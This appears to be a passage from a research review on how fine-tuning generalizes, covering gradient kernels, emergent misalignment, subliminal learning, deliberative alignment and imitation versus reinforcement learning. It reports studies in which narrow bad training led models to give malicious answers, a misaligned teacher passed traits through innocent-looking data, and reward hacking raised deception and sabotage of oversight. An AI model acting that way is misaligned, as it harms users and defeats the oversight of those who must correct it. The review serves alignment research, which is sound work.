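| One example | 10 | 1 |
| 100 examples of the same kind | 10 | 1 |
| 100 examples, all unlike one another | 1.09 | 1 |
| 100 unlike examples with no shared part | 0.09 | 0 |

Training on one kind of example mostly affects similar cases. When the examples are varied, the parts of their gradients that they don't share largely cancel, and a new case benefits almost as much as the training examples do. The shared part can therefore have a large effect even when any two gradients have low cosine similarity (0.1 here).

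The calculation doesn't identify what the shared part represents. Examples of honest answers may share honesty, but they may also share a polite tone or a standard layout.

### Whether examples of one behavior have parallel gradients

Sharma and Trivedi go further. They assume that a model represents each behavior as a consistent direction, so they expect examples of one behavior to have nearly parallel gradients. They did not measure this directly, but they based a shortcut on this expectation. It treats the kernel as equal for every pair of inputs, so it adds the same correction to the model's activations for every question. A second method keeps the real kernel by measuring how the activations change after a tiny training step on the examples.

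They tested both methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. These are the average accuracies, in percent, when the methods had only examples of the desired behavior:

| Model | No correction | Equal kernel | Real kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 62 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 49 | 50 | 84 |

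If the gradients were nearly parallel, the equal kernel and the real one should give similar results. On Qwen, the equal kernel achieved almost nothing and the real one worked well, so the gradients there don't seem to be nearly parallel.

A direct measurement also suggests that examples can have similar gradients merely because they share a format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and structured data. Gradient similarity was about 0.4 (after a correction for noise) between different tasks in the same format, but near zero between the same questions in different types of format. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early in pretraining onward.

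These were question-answering tasks, so the result may not carry over to moral conduct. Still, anyone who finds parallel gradients among examples of good behavior should first check whether the examples simply look alike as text. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts and found that similarity in meaning did not predict similarity in gradients.

Refusal training also leaves gaps, which later fine-tuning can widen even when none of the new examples looks harmful.

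### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behavior far outside that set. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the same insecure code was requested for a security course.

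*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

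The measured rates depend heavily on the questions asked. The rates for Betley and colleagues' model come from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The rates for advice come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), and those for unusual tastes come from *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms.

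| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 8 selected | 20% |
| Insecure code | 48 chosen in advance | 6% |
| Bad medical advice | 168 | 26.8% |
| Risky financial advice | 168 | 34.5% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 168 | 27.3% |
| Unusual aesthetic tastes | 8 | 5.9% |
| Scatological tastes | 8 | 4.5% |

The studies used different models and judges, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last two rows are hard to explain by malice, because preferring ugly music is harmless.

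#### An abstract trait

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a trait the model already represents. They split GPT-4o's activations into features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by adding single features to four other models.

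Nadaf tested whether such a trait is necessary. Before any bad training, Nadaf found a small set of directions in one 14-billion-parameter model that separated reckless from cautious speakers. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. This is good causal evidence for a trait, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the result doesn't show that the trait is needed only for the broad effect.

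#### A region of similar cases

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation with distance, as one would expect if a persona applied everywhere.

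The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. In the advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure code result does not have this problem with open-ended prompts.

Format mattered here too. Rewriting advice as code or code as advice, without changing the content, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. In one model, the internal directions behind the misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial training, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

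These findings rule out a single misalignment switch that every bad dataset turns on, but the model may still learn a trait. In the calculation with shared and specific parts, one training set has some effect everywhere and a larger effect nearby. Emergent misalignment follows a similar pattern, in that it reaches topics the training data never mentions and weakens as prompts become less similar to that data by the model's measure of similarity. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in moderately to highly similar directions.

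#### What the gradients show

Nadaf calculated the first step Adam would take on insecure code. That step depends only on the signs of the gradient, as in Malladi and colleagues' kernel for fine-tuning. In 69 percent of 75 groups of test prompts, it moved the model further toward misaligned answers than a step on the same code framed as educational, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two versions had in common. The gradient from ordinary chat pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than the gradient from insecure code did.

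After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent for those trained on the educational version. This smaller model's answers therefore did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients before and after training. The researchers took misaligned answers from two models fine-tuned on insecure code and looked for the code examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the answers. A measure that doesn't distinguish insecure from secure code would rank the insecure example above the secure one in 50 percent of pairs.

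| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 43.1% | 86.5% |

The similarity between insecure code and harmful answers was weak or absent at the start of fine-tuning and became clear in only one of the models. A kernel fixed at its starting value would not have captured it, so describing fine-tuning as training with a fixed kernel does not fit well here. The later similarity may also be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause.

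Surface similarity alone can't explain emergent misalignment, since Python code and a question about earning money have little text in common. A trait the model already had better explains how broadly the misalignment spreads, and closeness in the model's representation explains why it spreads unevenly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as an open question.

### Subliminal learning

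A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't seem to contain it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only properly formatted numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model. When asked its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

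#### The gradient-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simple case. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that the teacher takes one small training step, which moves its weights by d. Let J(u) hold the gradients of the model's outputs on an unrelated input u. The teacher's outputs on u now differ from the student's by about J(u)d. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

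ηJ(u)ᵀJ(u)d

The dot product of this move with d is η‖J(u)d‖², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever u is. If the teacher's step lowered its loss on some task, a small enough student step lowers that loss too, or leaves it unchanged to first order.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this using kernels. For a model with one output, let K be the tangent kernel between the owl question and a number sequence. Training the teacher on owls changes its output on the numbers in proportion to K. When the student copies that change, its output on the owl question changes by another factor of K. The total effect is proportional to K², so the student's output on the owl question moves in the same direction as the teacher's even if K is small or negative.

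For example, suppose all gradients have length 1 and K is −0.1. If the teacher's step raises its owl output by 1, it lowers its output on the numbers by 0.1. A student that copies this drop raises its own owl output by 0.01. A hundred such inputs, with gradients at right angles to one another, would transfer the teacher's full increase of 1.

This also explains why the teacher and student need the same starting weights. If their starting weights differ, the effect is proportional to the teacher's K times the student's K. These two values can have opposite signs, so the contributions from many inputs tend to cancel.

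The theorem covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee alignment at later steps. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that moves further from the shared starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

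#### Measured effects in language models

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends heavily on context. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and varied the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. The table gives the percentage after fine-tuning.

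| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The preference was strong only when training and testing used the same named system prompt. Nief and colleagues trace most of the effect to what the model computes at a few repeated tokens, such as the name "Qwen". The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA update and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

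Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of the effect. The teacher's instruction shifts its activations in that direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the new preference. The effect of adding a preference's direction to an untrained model also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Four preferences whose directions had no effect on the model's answers did not transfer.

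In these experiments, the effect appeared with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found that a few very large gradients overwhelm the signal unless the optimizer rescales them. Since the theorem is about plain gradient steps, it can't fully explain the effect in language models.

The numbers don't resemble statements about animals, so similarity of content can't explain subliminal learning. The signal isn't a general property of the numbers either, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling them destroyed it. Gradient similarity between copies of the same model is a better explanation. The abstract trait matters after the copying. Blank and colleagues found that students copy even random directions, but a copied direction changes the student's preferences only if it already has a meaning in the model.

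A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through data that looks safe. The results for full fine-tuning and mismatched prompts suggest that this transfer is unreliable, at least for simple preferences.

### Demonstrations and stated principles

A demonstration contains a good answer but usually not the reason for it. Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which adds the reason. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant written safety policies, works through the policies, and then answers. Developers fine-tune a model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer so that it learns to recall and apply the policies itself.

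*STAR-1* (2025) describes how to build such data. Its policies cover eight categories of risk, and each policy states an objective and rules for responding. The project matched prompts with policies to get 41,000 combinations, then used these to produce a training set of about 1,000 examples.

The equation for one training step suggests why including reasons in the examples might help. Questions about medicines and tax may call for very different answers, but if the same rule covers both, the reasoning will overlap, which could increase the overlap between their gradients. Kim and colleagues' results point to the less welcome possibility that the gradients overlap because every example has the same layout of policy, reasoning and answer.

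A better score after deliberative alignment does not show which of these happened. When a stronger model writes the reasoning, the student may also benefit from that model's better judgment. A fair test would be to train two models on the same prompts and final answers, one with the reasoning and one without, and then test both on cases where following the principle and copying the most similar demonstration lead to different behavior, like the green circle in the experiments on colored shapes.

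Betley and colleagues' control with insecure code comes closest to such a test. The code stayed the same, but giving a legitimate purpose in the request largely prevented the broad misalignment. What a model learns from an example can therefore depend on the reason given with it. Nadaf failed to reproduce the contrast in a smaller model's answers, so it is uncertain how general this is.

Developers can also train on documents that describe the values a model should have, without a prompt or a model answer. Vetter and colleagues give some reason to think that descriptions can shape behavior. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. But they did not retrain a model without those stories to test whether they caused the misalignment. The experiments on reversed facts showed that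 models can store a fact without being able to use it, so a model that can recite a principle may still fail to act on it.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The main dispute over this method comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations. They trained models on tasks with text and images, then changed the rules or the visual setting. Reinforcement learning carried over to the new versions, unlike imitation. Their method also raised the best score on a navigation benchmark from 44.0 to 77.8 percent, though the earlier score was the previous record, not a result from imitation. They still needed some imitation first to stabilize the format of the model's answers.

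The equation for one step gives no reason to expect such a sharp divide. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, an answer y to a prompt z changes the preference at x by

Δm(x) ≈ ηA ∇m(x) · ∇log p(y | z)

where A is positive if the answer scored above average and negative if it scored below. Imitation uses the same kernel with A = 1 and answers that someone else supplied. Any difference in how far the two methods generalize has to come from the answers, their scores and the path that training takes.

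Later work supports this reading. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that another influential comparison trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it applies new ones more widely. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data are suitable.

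The amount of data also matters. Reinforcement learning generates many answers to each prompt, while imitation often has only a few. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*", compared the two on Qwen models. Imitation generalized much better when it had as many correct answers to train on as reinforcement learning. When both methods had the same budget for generating answers, they generalized equally well, and imitation did better if its data came from a careful mix of sources. These tests used reasoning tasks, so they are indirect evidence about values.

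Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behavior. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in a single subject, it became misaligned in other areas. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, although the training had supplied only scores, not examples of how such a character talks. Rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in real coding tests did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.
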